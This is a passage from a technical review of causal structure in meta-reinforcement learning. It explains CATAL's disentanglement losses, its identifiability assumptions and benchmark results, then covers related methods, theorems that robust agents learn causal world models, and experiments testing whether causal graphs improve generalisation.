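2. The matrix L does the same for dimension j.
3. The matrix H centres both, so that their rows and columns average zero.
4. The trace multiplies the centred matrices entry by entry and adds up the products.

The result is large if samples that are alike in one dimension are also alike in the other. For example, if we use all four tasks in the table and set the similarity to 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, the centred entries are ½ and −½. For f and t, the products cancel, so HSIC is 0. If the second dimension copied the first, all 16 products would be ¼, and HSIC would be 4/9 ≈ 0.44.

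HSIC measures dependence in the training data, including any dependence between the factors. In the earlier example of a recombined task, mass and friction are perfectly correlated across the two training tasks, so a correct representation gets the same penalty as one whose second dimension copies the first. The penalty is appropriate only if the factors vary independently across the training tasks.

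### Estimating which factors changed

The second addition compares two transitions, which may come from different tasks. If a factor is the same in both, its dimension should be too. An indicator I has one entry per dimension, 1 for a factor that changed and 0 for one that did not, and the consistency penalty is

average over i of (1 − Iᵢ)(z₁ᵢ − z₂ᵢ)²

Here z₁ and z₂ are the representations of the two transitions. The recordings don't say which factors changed, so CATAL estimates the indicator from the encoder's own output. If δᵢ is the difference between the two means in dimension i, the estimate is

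Îᵢ = σ((a + b|δᵢ| + c|δᵢ|²) / C)

where σ is the logistic function, C is a constant, and training adjusts a, b and c. A large difference counts as evidence that the factor changed, and a small one as noise.

Suppose z₁ = (1.0, 0.4) and z₂ = (−1.0, 0.6). The differences are 2 and 0.2. With a = −2.7, b = 2.45, c = 0 and C = 1, the indicator is about (0.9, 0.1). The consistency penalty is then (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.04)/2 = 0.218. Most of it comes from the first dimension, despite that dimension's smaller weight, because its difference is much larger.

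The third addition, remapping, alters z before it reaches the decoder. It replaces dimensions that seem unchanged with their average z̄ over the two transitions:

z̃₁ = Î ⊙ z₁ + (1 − Î) ⊙ z̄

In the example, z̄ = (0, 0.5), so the two entries of the remapped z₁ are

0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.49

The first dimension keeps most of its value, while the second moves almost to the average. The decoder must therefore predict the next state and reward mainly from the dimensions that differ. Locatello and colleagues had used the same kind of averaging for pairs of images.

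The formula for CATAL's indicator has a weakness. If a becomes very large during training, every entry of Î approaches 1. The consistency penalty then vanishes and remapping leaves z unchanged, so the decoder loses no information. None of the three losses discourages this. Locatello and colleagues avoid the problem with a fixed rule. They measure the distance between the two distributions in each dimension and set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest distances, so at least one dimension always counts as unchanged.

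### What the theorem covers

Cong and colleagues prove component-wise identifiability, with one dimension of z for each true factor, under three assumptions:

- Comparing pairs of transitions can isolate every factor. Let S and S′ be the sets of factors that stay the same in two randomly chosen pairs. For each factor i, there must be some probability that S and S′ have only i in common.
- For any given state and action, the next state and reward determine all the factors, with a smooth inverse function.
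- The data come from the assumed process, in which the factors are independent and a set I of them takes new values between the two transitions of a pair.

Suppose the factors are mass, friction and target. If one pair differs only in target and another only in friction, mass is the only factor that doesn't differ within either pair.

Cong and colleagues point out that this fails when a factor never changes, as when all training robots have the same mass, because the data then contain no information about its effect. It also fails when a factor changes in every pair, because nothing then distinguishes it from the other factors that vary.

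The second case may be common. When mass and friction come from a continuous range, two tasks practically never share a value, so every factor changes between them. Pairs from the same task don't help, because no factor changes within a task. The assumption is more realistic when each factor has only a few possible values and the tasks combine them in different ways.

To cope with limited variety, CATAL divides z into one part for factors that are constant across all tasks, a second for factors that change between some tasks, and a third for factors that always change. The estimated indicator applies only to the second part. The third part has no consistency penalty or remapping, and the policy receives only the second and third parts. This can separate the groups from each other, but it does not separate two factors that both always change.

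The second assumption is strict because it applies to single transitions. If the robot on a line does not push, it stays where it is on any ground, so the transition contains no information about friction. Even after a push, the reward −|x′ − g| is the same for two targets at equal distances on either side of x′.

The theorem also does not cover the estimated indicator, because it assumes that the set I is given in the data. In practice, the encoder affects the indicator, which in turn helps train the encoder. Suppose the encoder has learned the mixed representation from the first table, and friction changes from smooth to rough while the target stays near. Both dimensions then change from 0 to 1. With the true indicator (1, 0), the consistency penalty would count the change in the second dimension as an error. But the two differences are equal, so the estimated indicator can mark both dimensions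 as changed, in which case the penalty would not correct the mixture.

The independence penalty can detect this mixture, because f − t is always 0 when f + t is 0 or 2. But it cannot detect the mixtures in the earlier example, because they were independent and normally distributed, just like the ball's position and the lamp's brightness.

Earlier theorems differ in how much they require the learner to know. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) studies pairs for which the learner knows which factors are shared. Locatello and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Cong and colleagues under the same condition on S and S′, but they require the learner to know only how many factors changed. Their threshold rule estimates this number correctly if the encoder is already disentangled. They acknowledge that the rule has no formal guarantee for arbitrary data, but it worked reliably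 in a study of more than 15,000 models on five image datasets. CATAL's indicator might also work in practice, although it lacks their rule's fixed threshold.

### Returns on new tasks

Cong and colleagues tested CATAL on four simulated robots, with 20 training and 20 test tasks each. Several properties varied at once, including mass, damping, friction and inertia. The recordings contain 200 trajectories per task. They compared CATAL with offline PEARL, FOCAL, CORRO and CSRO. All methods learned their policies with BRAC, an offline algorithm that penalises departures from the behaviour policy.

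CATAL's learning curves ended above those of the competing methods for all four robots on recombined tasks. The next table gives average returns on held-out and out-of-range tasks, and the drop from the first to the second. PEARL and FOCAL never had the highest return among the competing methods.

| Robot | CORRO: held-out, out-of-range, fall | CSRO: held-out, out-of-range, fall | CATAL: held-out, out-of-range, fall |
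|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | −196.8, −257.8, 61.0 | −197.8, −211.5, 13.7 | −150.2, −184.2, 34.0 |
| Ant | 177.1, 136.4, 40.7 | 106.4, 67.3, 39.1 | 197.0, 164.7, 32.3 |
| Hopper | 261.8, 212.8, 49.0 | 232.6, 188.4, 44.2 | 289.9, 243.6, 46.3 |
| Walker | 270.1, 214.4, 55.7 | 297.8, 230.3, 67.5 | 318.3, 256.3, 62.0 |

CATAL has the highest return in every row, on both held-out and out-of-range tasks. Its out-of-range lead is clear on Half-Cheetah, where it beats CSRO by 27 points and each method's return varies by about 7. The lead is less clear on Hopper, where it beats CORRO by 31 points but both methods' returns vary by about 29.

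In absolute terms, CSRO's return falls less than CATAL's on Half-Cheetah and Hopper, and CORRO's falls less on Walker. As a share of the held-out return, CATAL's loss is the smallest of the five methods on Ant (16%), Hopper (16%) and Walker (19%), though CORRO's loss on Walker is close, at 21%. CATAL's main advantage is therefore a higher return on new tasks in general, with at most a small extra benefit outside the training range.

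CORRO (Yuan and Lu, 2022, *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*) and CSRO (*Context Shift Reduction for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*) aim to reduce the influence of the behaviour policy on z, not to separate the factors.

Cong and colleagues do not compare CATAL with CausalCOMRL, the closest causal method. They object that CausalCOMRL needs annotated task factors, whereas CATAL needs only the information that tasks differ. This is only partly right, because Zhang and colleagues give CausalCOMRL's encoder the task's goal but no annotations of mass or friction. Returns from the two studies are not comparable because the tasks and offline algorithms differ.

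### Removing the parts one at a time

Cong and colleagues also trained versions of CATAL without some of its additions. Each pair of numbers gives the return on held-out tasks, then on out-of-range tasks.

| Version | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full CATAL | −150.2, −184.2 | 197.0, 164.7 | 289.9, 243.6 | 318.3, 256.3 |
| no consistency penalty | −201.3, −213.5 | 173.7, 124.5 | 252.5, 146.1 | 231.4, 178.4 |
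| first row labelled CATAL-I | −157.2, −251.5 | 174.2, 159.3 | 196.6, 159.9 | 242.8, 164.2 |
| second row labelled CATAL-I | −171.4, −238.9 | 186.1, 147.8 | 182.3, 171.6 | 228.7, 176.4 |
| none of the three additions | −189.5, −208.7 | 167.4, 123.3 | 243.6, 161.2 | 214.8, 150.3 |

Two rows in the published table have the same label. One must be the version without the independence penalty and the other the version without remapping, so the effect of each part remains uncertain.

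The full method is best in every column. On Hopper and Walker, the version without the additions scores below CORRO on both held-out and out-of-range tasks, so CATAL's whole lead there comes from the additions. On Half-Cheetah, that version already scores slightly above every competing method.

This comparison is also a better test of whether the additions help outside the training range, because everything else stays the same. With the additions, the fall shrinks from 82.4 to 46.3 on Hopper and from 44.1 to 32.3 on Ant. It hardly changes on Walker, from 64.5 to 62.0, and grows on Half-Cheetah, from 19.2 to 34.0.

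Removing one part sometimes hurts performance more than removing all three. On out-of-range Half-Cheetah tasks, the two versions labelled CATAL-I score −251.5 and −238.9, while the version with none of the three parts scores −208.7, so the parts evidently depend on each other. The ablations do not include recombined tasks, where separate dimensions should help most.

### Measuring whether the factors are separate

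Cong and colleagues check the representations with t-SNE plots. They set the mass to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 times the default, and the three settings form clearly separate groups for all four robots. But as with CausalCOMRL, such plots cannot show whether a factor has its own dimension.

Nakhaei and colleagues also consider such plots too dependent on their settings, so they compare z with the true factors instead. They use two sets of measures, DCI and InfoMEC. DCI scores disentanglement (whether each dimension tracks only one factor), completeness (whether a single dimension captures each factor) and informativeness (how well z predicts the factors). InfoMEC measures similar properties using information theory.

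Nakhaei and colleagues applied both to a Half-Cheetah whose torso length and target speed varied. Training the encoder to predict several steps ahead in a learned state space separated the two factors better than one-step prediction or multi-step prediction of the raw state. Adding a contrastive loss made z more informative, and the combination gave the best representations. None of these versions had an independence penalty or an indicator of changed factors, so separate dimensions can emerge, at least in part, from a better prediction task. They did not test CATAL, so it is unknown which approach separates the factors better.

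### Splitting the context without causal claims

Mu, Zhuang and colleagues (2022) had already split the task representation into several vectors in *Decomposed Mutual Information Optimization for Generalized Context in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, DOMINO, trains by interacting with the environment rather than from recordings. It uses a contrastive loss to estimate how much information the context vector contains about the agent's trajectories. They split the representation because this estimate cannot exceed log K when there are K trajectories to choose from.

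If the true amount of information is 6 nats, a single vector needs at least e⁶ ≈ 403 trajectories for an accurate estimate. Two independent vectors with 3 nats each need only e³ ≈ 20. DOMINO therefore trains each vector with its own contrastive loss and penalises information that the vectors share. It also trains a network to predict the next states from all the vectors together.

Mu and colleagues call mass, damping and similar properties "confounders", but they learn no causal graph and do not claim to identify causes. Like CATAL's theorem, their argument assumes that the factors are independent. They set the number of vectors by hand to match the number of factors. In one family with three factors, DOMINO still beat T-MCL, an earlier context-based method, when the number of vectors was wrong.

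Mu and colleagues compared DOMINO with MINO, the same method with a single vector, and used PPO to learn the policy. For Half-Cheetah and Ant, mass and damping were 0.75 to 1.25 times the default in training and 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 or 1.6 times the default in testing.

| Robot | Training tasks: MINO, DOMINO | Out-of-range tasks: MINO, DOMINO |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1973, 2472 | 824, 1034 |
| Ant | 194, 227 | 184, 216 |
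| Hopper | 1109, 1409 | 964, 1137 |

The split raised the return by 25% on Half-Cheetah and 17% on Ant, both in training and outside the training range. On Hopper, the gain was larger in training. DOMINO scored higher than MINO on the test tasks of all eight families, but each lead was smaller than DOMINO's variation between runs. As with CATAL, the split seems to improve the policy in general more than it improves generalisation beyond the training range.

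When Mu and colleagues varied only the mass, one of DOMINO's two vectors separated the settings clearly and the other much less so. When they varied only the damping, the reverse happened. The vectors can therefore roughly divide mass and damping between them without an indicator of which factor changed.

### When the trainer knows which factor changed

CATAL has to estimate which factors changed, but in a simulator the trainer often knows. DMCM, the method in *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), uses this knowledge. It gives each labelled factor its own context vector and orders the training tasks so that only one factor changes from each task to the next. It then updates only the vector for that factor.

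The researchers first tested DMCM on predicting sine curves, a supervised problem. They divided amplitude and phase into five intervals each and left out 10, 15 or 20 of the 25 combinations during training. With all combinations present, CAVIA, which uses a single context vector, had the lowest error. With combinations missing, DMCM's error was lower and varied less. This is direct evidence that separate vectors help with tasks that combine familiar factors in new ways.

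In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk over difficult terrain, mostly stairs. One vector described the terrain, and the other described the robot's properties, such as its payload. A dynamics model learned these vectors, and the walking policy received them as inputs. The table gives the number of successes in 2,000 trials.

| Test condition | No context | Single vector (CAVIA) | Separate vectors (DMCM) |
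|---|---|---|---|
| within the training range | 1,580 | 1,905 | 1,892 |
| terrain out of range | 205 | 149 | 281 |
| robot properties out of range | 48 | 500 | 602 |

Separate vectors made no difference within the training range but helped outside it, as one would expect if separating the factors improves generalisation itself. Neither CATAL nor DOMINO shows this pattern as clearly. But the gains are limited, since the robot failed in 86% of trials on the unfamiliar terrain.

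Separate vectors also let an agent reuse what it has learned about one factor. Kim and colleagues reduced the stiffness of a real robot's joint control below the training range and recorded 20 seconds of walking on flat ground. They combined the vector for the robot's properties from this recording with a terrain vector learned elsewhere. The robot then climbed stairs, which it could not do with vectors adapted only to the flat-ground recording.

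## Causal knowledge that arises without being built in

CausalCOMRL, CATAL and DMCM all build separate factors or a causal graph into the agent. Enough varied training might make this unnecessary, because an agent that encounters many different causal structures has to learn to tell them apart. A 2019 experiment tested this idea on small graphs, and several later theorems describe what an adaptable agent must know, whatever its architecture.

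### A recurrent agent on five-variable graphs

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network of the same type as RL². Every episode had its own causal graph over five variables. Each variable was the sum of its direct causes, with weights of 1 or −1, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent saw only four of the variables. The fifth had no causes of its own and could act as a hidden confounder.

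1. In each of the first four steps, the agent picks a variable and sees a sample in which that variable is 5.
2. The environment then sets a random visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which one.
3. The agent picks a variable and earns its value as the reward.

Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and avoiding the variable at −5 earns 0. To earn more, the agent has to find out which variables rise when that one falls. Correlations can mislead it here. Take an invented graph in which, apart from noise,

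W = V

X = −V

Y = −X − V − W

The environment sets X to −5 from outside, which gives no information about V, so V and W average 0 and Y averages 5. If X had happened to be −5 without intervention, V and W would average 2.5 and Y would average 0, so V or W would look like the best choice.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested eight copies of each agent on 408 graphs. None of these graphs had occurred in training, even with the variables in a different order. The three settings differed in what the agent's choices did:

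| Setting | Effect of picking a variable | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| observational | shows a sample in which it happened to be 5 | the best possible player that uses only correlations | higher reward, p = 0.00006 |
| interventional | sets it to 5 | the observational agent | slightly higher reward, p = 0.06 |
| counterfactual | sets it to 5, and the final question reuses the noise from the last step | the interventional agent | higher reward, p = 0.00002 |

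The gains occurred where causal reasoning should help. The observational agent beat the correlation-only player only when the variable at −5 had a visible or hidden cause, because setting a variable is otherwise equivalent to observing it. The interventional agent had a clear advantage when a hidden common cause linked that variable to others (p = 0.00001). The counterfactual agent was asked what would have happened in the previous step if a different variable had been set. It had an advantage only when several variables had the same expected value and only noise distinguished them. In all three settings, agents that chose their own experiments earned more than agents given random ones.

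The observational result depends on how the researchers generated the data. If V causes X with weight −1, then X averages −5 in samples where V is 5, but V averages only −2.5 in samples where X is 5. This asymmetry reveals the direction of the arrow, and it exists because all variables have equally strong noise and all arrows have weights of the same size. With arbitrary noise levels and weights, both directions could fit the data equally well. The agent evidently learned to exploit these regularities, which all its training graphs shared.

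The number of graphs is a more serious limit. Five variables allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs, and the agent could train on all but the 408 test graphs. Its 10 million training steps make at least 2 million episodes, or about 34 per graph. By comparison, the offline experiments with CausalCOMRL and CATAL each had 20 training tasks. Dasgupta and colleagues also tried six variables, which allow about 14 million graphs, but ten variables would allow about 3 × 10²¹. The agent also received the variables as a list, so it never had to extract them from images.

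*A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery* (2022) describes an agent that outputs an explicit causal graph for a new environment without changing its weights. Training it takes more knowledge, however. According to *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023), the trainer must know the true causal model of every training environment, because the reward depends on how close the agent's graph is to the true one.

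### What the memory of a recurrent agent contains

Dasgupta and colleagues inferred causal reasoning from behaviour, while other researchers have examined what recurrent agents store in memory. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared such agents with the best possible learners on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two sources of reward, called arms. When each choice gives either a fixed reward or nothing, the best learner only needs to count each arm's successes and failures. If all reward rates are equally likely at first, an arm with three successes and one failure has an estimated rate of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.67.

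The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the best learners. Mikulik and colleagues also trained a second network to translate one learner's memory states into the other's, and the translation was accurate in almost all cases. However, memory states from untrained networks often translated about as well, so this accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the memory of RL² holds a belief about which task the agent faces. They compared RL² with an agent whose memory was erased after each episode but that was told the task's identity from the second episode on. In a bandit where one of two arms always pays, both agents guessed once and then chose correctly, earning 9.5 out of 10 on average. They also behaved alike in a corridor with a goal at one end. Knowing the task was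 therefore enough to reproduce RL²'s behaviour, although this does not prove that RL²'s memory contains nothing else.

A belief about the task is updated by Bayes' rule:

new belief in task i ∝ old belief in task i × P(latest observation and reward | task i)

The agent can calculate the last factor only if it has learned how each task works, which explains why RL² can appear to plan even though it trains without an explicit model. The same formula suggests why it fails on unfamiliar tasks. Alver and Precup cite RL²'s poor results on new tasks in Meta-World and a simulated Ant that learned to run forwards but could not run backwards.

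In the earlier example, the robot never trains on the combination of rough ground and a far target. It can represent that combination with separate beliefs about the ground and the target, but not with a belief over its three training tasks. Both kinds of belief work equally well in training, so the reward does not favour the separate beliefs.

More recent work suggests that an agent can behave well without learning a minimal representation. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) describes RL² agents whose policies are close to optimal but whose representations differ from the minimal belief that an optimal policy requires. In a bandit task, adding modules that predict future inputs brought the representations closer to that belief.

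Transformers that adapt from context can also acquire general knowledge about how actions work. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a transformer trained on many navigation tasks found shortcuts to the reward and learned to infer which action reverses another. Given the same data from a new task, it did better than Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values. But the Q-learning agents had no experience of related tasks, so the comparison shows the value of prior training and does not isolate the effect of causal knowledge. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) cites earlier work in which transformers coped with tasks slightly outside their training distribution.

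### Why an adaptable agent must know causes

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent copes with many changes to its environment, its behaviour contains a causal model. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms.

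In their model, an agent makes one decision D and receives a utility U that depends on D and on variables in the environment. Its regret δ is the difference between the best possible expected utility and its own. A local intervention replaces a variable's value by some function of that value, for instance by a constant. A mixture applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The theorem has four main assumptions:

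- The decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment variables.
- The agent performs well under all mixtures of local interventions on all environment variables, including hidden ones.
- Whoever extracts the causal model knows the utility function.

If the agent decides optimally under all these changes, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that directly or indirectly influences the utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters, such as ones that make a variable change the spread of the utility but never its average.

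The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns 1 if its decision D equals Y and 0 otherwise. The agent observes neither variable, only which intervention has taken place. Let Y be 0 in 70% of cases when X is set to 0, a probability taken from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

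1. When X is set to 0, the agent chooses D = 0.
2. When Y is set to 1, it chooses D = 1.
3. In a mixture with probability q of the first intervention, D = 0 earns 0.7q on average and D = 1 earns 1 − 0.7q. The agent therefore switches at q = 1/1.4 = 5/7.
4. An observer who sees the switch at 5/7 can calculate P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 1/(2 × 5/7) = 0.7.
5. The same procedure with X set to 1 gives P(Y = 0 | do(X = 1)) = 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, X affects Y.

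For larger graphs, Richens and Everitt start with the direct causes of the utility and work backwards one variable at a time. They also prove that when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities is small and grows in proportion to δ, although weak arrows can go undetected. A converse theorem shows that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

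The agent has "learned" the causal model only in the sense that the model can be calculated from its policy. A table listing the right decision for every intervention would satisfy the theorem without storing a graph. Real agents also seldom have to handle such a wide range of interventions. A robot trained under varying mass and friction has to cope with interventions on only two variables, so its policy need not reveal the rest of the graph.

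The first assumption excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, where actions change later states. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed this assumption and applied the result to sequential decisions with partial observations. Their shorter paper shows a drawback of doing so. Its algorithm requires optimal policies and does not recover the mechanisms of variables that the decision directly affects, which are often the ones a robot most needs to know.

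### Agents that can reach many goals

Coping with new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in one fixed environment whose state it fully observes. The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and n is the largest number of steps. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines every transition probability P up to an error of at most

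√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability itself. With P = 0.01 and 101 steps it is 0.015, so the agent may not have learned that the transition is possible.

The proof again relies on choices between two options. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.7. Before trying it ten times, the agent must commit to either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes". The chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. A perfect agent therefore switches options between k = 6 and k = 7, so we can infer that the success rate is close to 0.7.

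Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not know any transition probabilities. They tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with longer goals, roughly as the theorem predicts.

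Two papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose randomly and see only part of the state, and requires them to succeed on far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals. For partly observed environments, Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for different predictions, although its behaviour may no longer reveal the true transition probabilities.

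A transition model contains much of the causal knowledge in AdaRL's masks. If no variable affects another within a time step, P(s′ | s, a) determines which variables each variable's next value depends on. But it generally doesn't determine effects within a time step, and Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs to know these for some new environments, though not for new goals. An agent also can't predict what will happen at one level of friction from a transition model for another level alone.

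Nayebi also proves that transition probabilities are not enough to answer counterfactual questions. For example, two actions might each succeed half the time, with either one coin toss deciding both outcomes or a separate toss deciding each. The transition probabilities are the same either way. But if the first action has just failed, taking the second instead would certainly have failed too if the toss was shared, and would have had an even chance of success if the tosses were separate. Dasgupta and colleagues' agent learned to answer such questions because its reward depended on them. Nayebi concludes more generally that the only distinctions an agent must represent to perform well are those its tasks test.

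### Varied tasks or explicit structure

None of these theorems shows how to train the agent. They assume it already succeeds and give no estimate of how many tasks or samples it needs to get there, with or without an explicit graph. Richens and Everitt warn that an incentive to learn a causal model is not enough if the model cannot be identified from the training data.

An explicit graph can save data when there are few tasks. Suppose tasks differ in friction, target distance and camera brightness, each with ten possible values, giving 1,000 combinations. An agent that knows each factor enters only one equation can see every value of every factor in ten tasks. Without that knowledge, it may be unable to tell the factors apart from the same ten tasks, and would then need more tasks in which they vary independently. A causal model can also be quicker to update. In a problem with one cause and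 one effect, *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) found that the causal model adapted much faster when the change affected the cause.

This advantage can disappear once the training tasks cover enough combinations. In Kim and colleagues' test on sine curves, separate vectors helped only when combinations were missing from training. An explicit graph can also be wrong, and in Ghosh's experiments a corrupted mask was worse than none. Where a simulator can easily generate thousands of varied tasks, it may be simpler to let the agent learn the structure itself.

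Bareinboim and colleagues are sceptical of this route, arguing that more data, memory and computation will not solve every decision problem. They attribute current systems' brittleness and need for large amounts of data to the lack of an explicit language for causal mechanisms. Dasgupta and colleagues' agent is a small-scale counterexample, since it learned to reason about causes without such a language. But its success with hidden confounders depended on running its own experiments. An offline agent with recordings from 20 tasks cannot run experiments and has too little variety in its data, so it has the most to gain from structure that somebody else supplies.

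## Tests of whether causal structure improves generalisation

To find out whether causal structure helps agents generalise, researchers have to separate its effect from that of everything else that changes when they add it. Most studies that try this test prediction, and only a few test agents.

### What a fair test needs

A comparison can attribute a gain to causal structure if it meets four conditions:

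- The experimenters know the true graph, so they can tell a correct graph from a wrong one.
- They control the shift, meaning they choose which mechanism differs between training and test, and by how much.
- All versions get the same data and the same tuning effort.
- The versions differ only in the causal part.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks because a masked model has fewer inputs, which reduces overfitting whether or not those inputs are causes. A good control is therefore a wrong causal graph with the same number of arrows.

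The experiments on adaptation methods only partly meet these conditions. Removing the masks from AdaRL or CSR changes little else in either method. However, replacing CausalCOMRL's causal encoder probably also removed the method's information about the goal, and CATAL's ablations do not include recombined tasks.

### The same networks with different graphs

Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, come closest to a fair test. They generated data from random causal graphs with 10 or 20 variables, then trained one small network per variable to predict it from the others. The architecture was always the same, and only the permitted inputs and the training procedure differed:

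| Version | Inputs for predicting a variable |
|---|---|
| true graph | its direct causes |
| reversed graph | its direct effects |
| undirected graph | its direct causes and effects |
| learned graph | the causes that an algorithm inferred from data |
| no graph | all other variables |
| no graph, trained with MAML | all other variables |

The reversed graph has the same number of arrows as the true one, so it controls for sparsity. In the test, the researchers set one variable to a random value, an intervention that had not occurred in training, and each version predicted every variable from the others.

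With as few as 100 training samples, the versions with the true or learned graph predicted better than those without a graph. Their advantage was larger when the true graph had more variables or fewer arrows, and it shrank as the training data grew to 2,000 samples. The reversed graph did worse than the true one in every setting, so sparsity alone does not explain the benefit.

But the version with the best average was the undirected graph, which also uses effects as inputs. Effects are often good evidence. A speedometer, for example, helps to predict a car's speed although it does not influence it:

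pedal → speed → speedometer

This evidence becomes misleading if someone sets the speedometer by hand. The average hides such cases, so Scherrer and colleagues scored the direct causes of the changed variable separately. They used 1,000 training samples and sparse graphs with 20 variables, a setting in which all versions had similar averages. The versions that used effects as inputs sometimes failed catastrophically on these direct causes, while those with the true or learned graph predicted them as well as before. The causal versions did worse on variables without causes, because they have no inputs for these variables and can only predict their overall frequencies.

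Using a causal graph therefore protected against one kind of failure but caused some loss of accuracy elsewhere. The experiment covers only variables that the model observes directly, with no hidden common causes, and it tests predictions rather than actions.

### Whether causal models adapt faster

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that, among candidate models of some data, the one with the true causal graph adapts fastest to an intervention because it has the fewest mechanisms to correct. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* tested this for one cause and one effect, and used convergence results for gradient descent to argue that adaptation speed depends on how far the parameters have to move.

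Having fewer mechanisms to correct does not guarantee that a model needs a smaller total change, as an invented example shows. A cause C is 1 half the time, and its effect E has the same value as C in 90% of cases. The causal model stores three probabilities, one for C and one for E given each value of C. The reversed model stores one for E and one for C given each value of E. The table gives the sum of the squared changes in log-odds that each model needs.

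| What changes | Causal model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| C is now 1 in 90% of cases | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| E is now 1 in 90% of cases, whatever C is | 19.3 | 14.5 |

In the first row, the causal model has to correct one number and the reversed model has to correct all three. In the second row, the causal model again has to correct only one number, the probability of E when C is 0, but by a large amount, from 0.1 to 0.9. The reversed model has to correct all three numbers by half as much each, which is a shorter distance overall.

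The analysis showed the same pattern in general. The causal model adapts faster after a change in the cause, but the reversed model is sometimes faster after a change in the effect. This refutes the conjecture in its general form. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a third variable, a sensitive attribute such as gender. The causal model then starts closer to the new optimum in several scenarios, though one of them requires an extra condition. If only the distribution of the sensitive attribute changes, the two models adapt equally fast.

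Scherrer and colleagues measured adaptation on their larger graphs by fine-tuning each version on data from a new intervention. All the versions with restricted inputs adapted considerably faster than those without a graph, but the true graph was only slightly faster than the reversed and undirected ones. Most of the speed seems to come from having few inputs, and only a little from having the right ones. With 1 to 10 new samples, the versions without a graph overfitted because they changed many networks for variables the intervention had not affected. The causal versions mainly changed the network for the affected variable.

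That supports the idea behind change factors. When new data were scarce, updating only the affected network made the causal versions faster still. Updating each network more strongly the worse it fit the new data also sped them up, without requiring anyone to know in advance what had changed.

### Environments with an adjustable graph

Reinforcement learning needs its own test environments because an agent's actions affect the data it sees. CausalWorld, a benchmark from 2020, simulates a three-fingered robot that pushes, lifts and stacks blocks. The experimenter can change the blocks' mass, size, colour and other properties one at a time, which allows a controlled shift between training and testing. But the laws of physics fix how these properties interact, so the experimenter cannot freely vary the causal graph.

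Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, built two simpler environments for such tests. In the first, blocks of different weights stand on a grid, and a heavier block can push a lighter one. The intensity of a block's colour may show its weight, or the weight may be hidden, so that the agent has to push blocks to discover it. The second environment imitates chemical reactions. When the agent changes the colour of one object, the colours of others can change too, according to a graph that the experimenter chooses, such as a long chain.

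Ke and colleagues trained four kinds of world model on images from these environments. Two were autoencoders that represented the whole scene in one vector. The third, a graph neural network, represented each object separately and modelled undirected interactions between pairs. The fourth, a modular network, also represented objects separately but learned directed interactions, so one object could affect another without being affected by it.

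The models with separate objects generally predicted better, and agents that used them came closer to a target arrangement of blocks. They also did better in new environments whose graph resembled the one in training. The modular network performed best with larger graphs and longer chains of effects, though its performance declined too. Its ten-step prediction score fell from over 90 out of 100 with three blocks to about 50 with five. In graphs where each action affects at most one other object, an ordinary autoencoder was among the best models.

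These results show that a modular architecture helps, but they don't show that a correct causal graph helps. Ke and colleagues knew the true graph but didn't give it to any of the models, and the architectures differed in other ways besides the direction of the arrows. One could isolate the effect of the graph by giving the same modular network the true arrows, the reversed arrows or all possible arrows, as Scherrer and colleagues later did for prediction.

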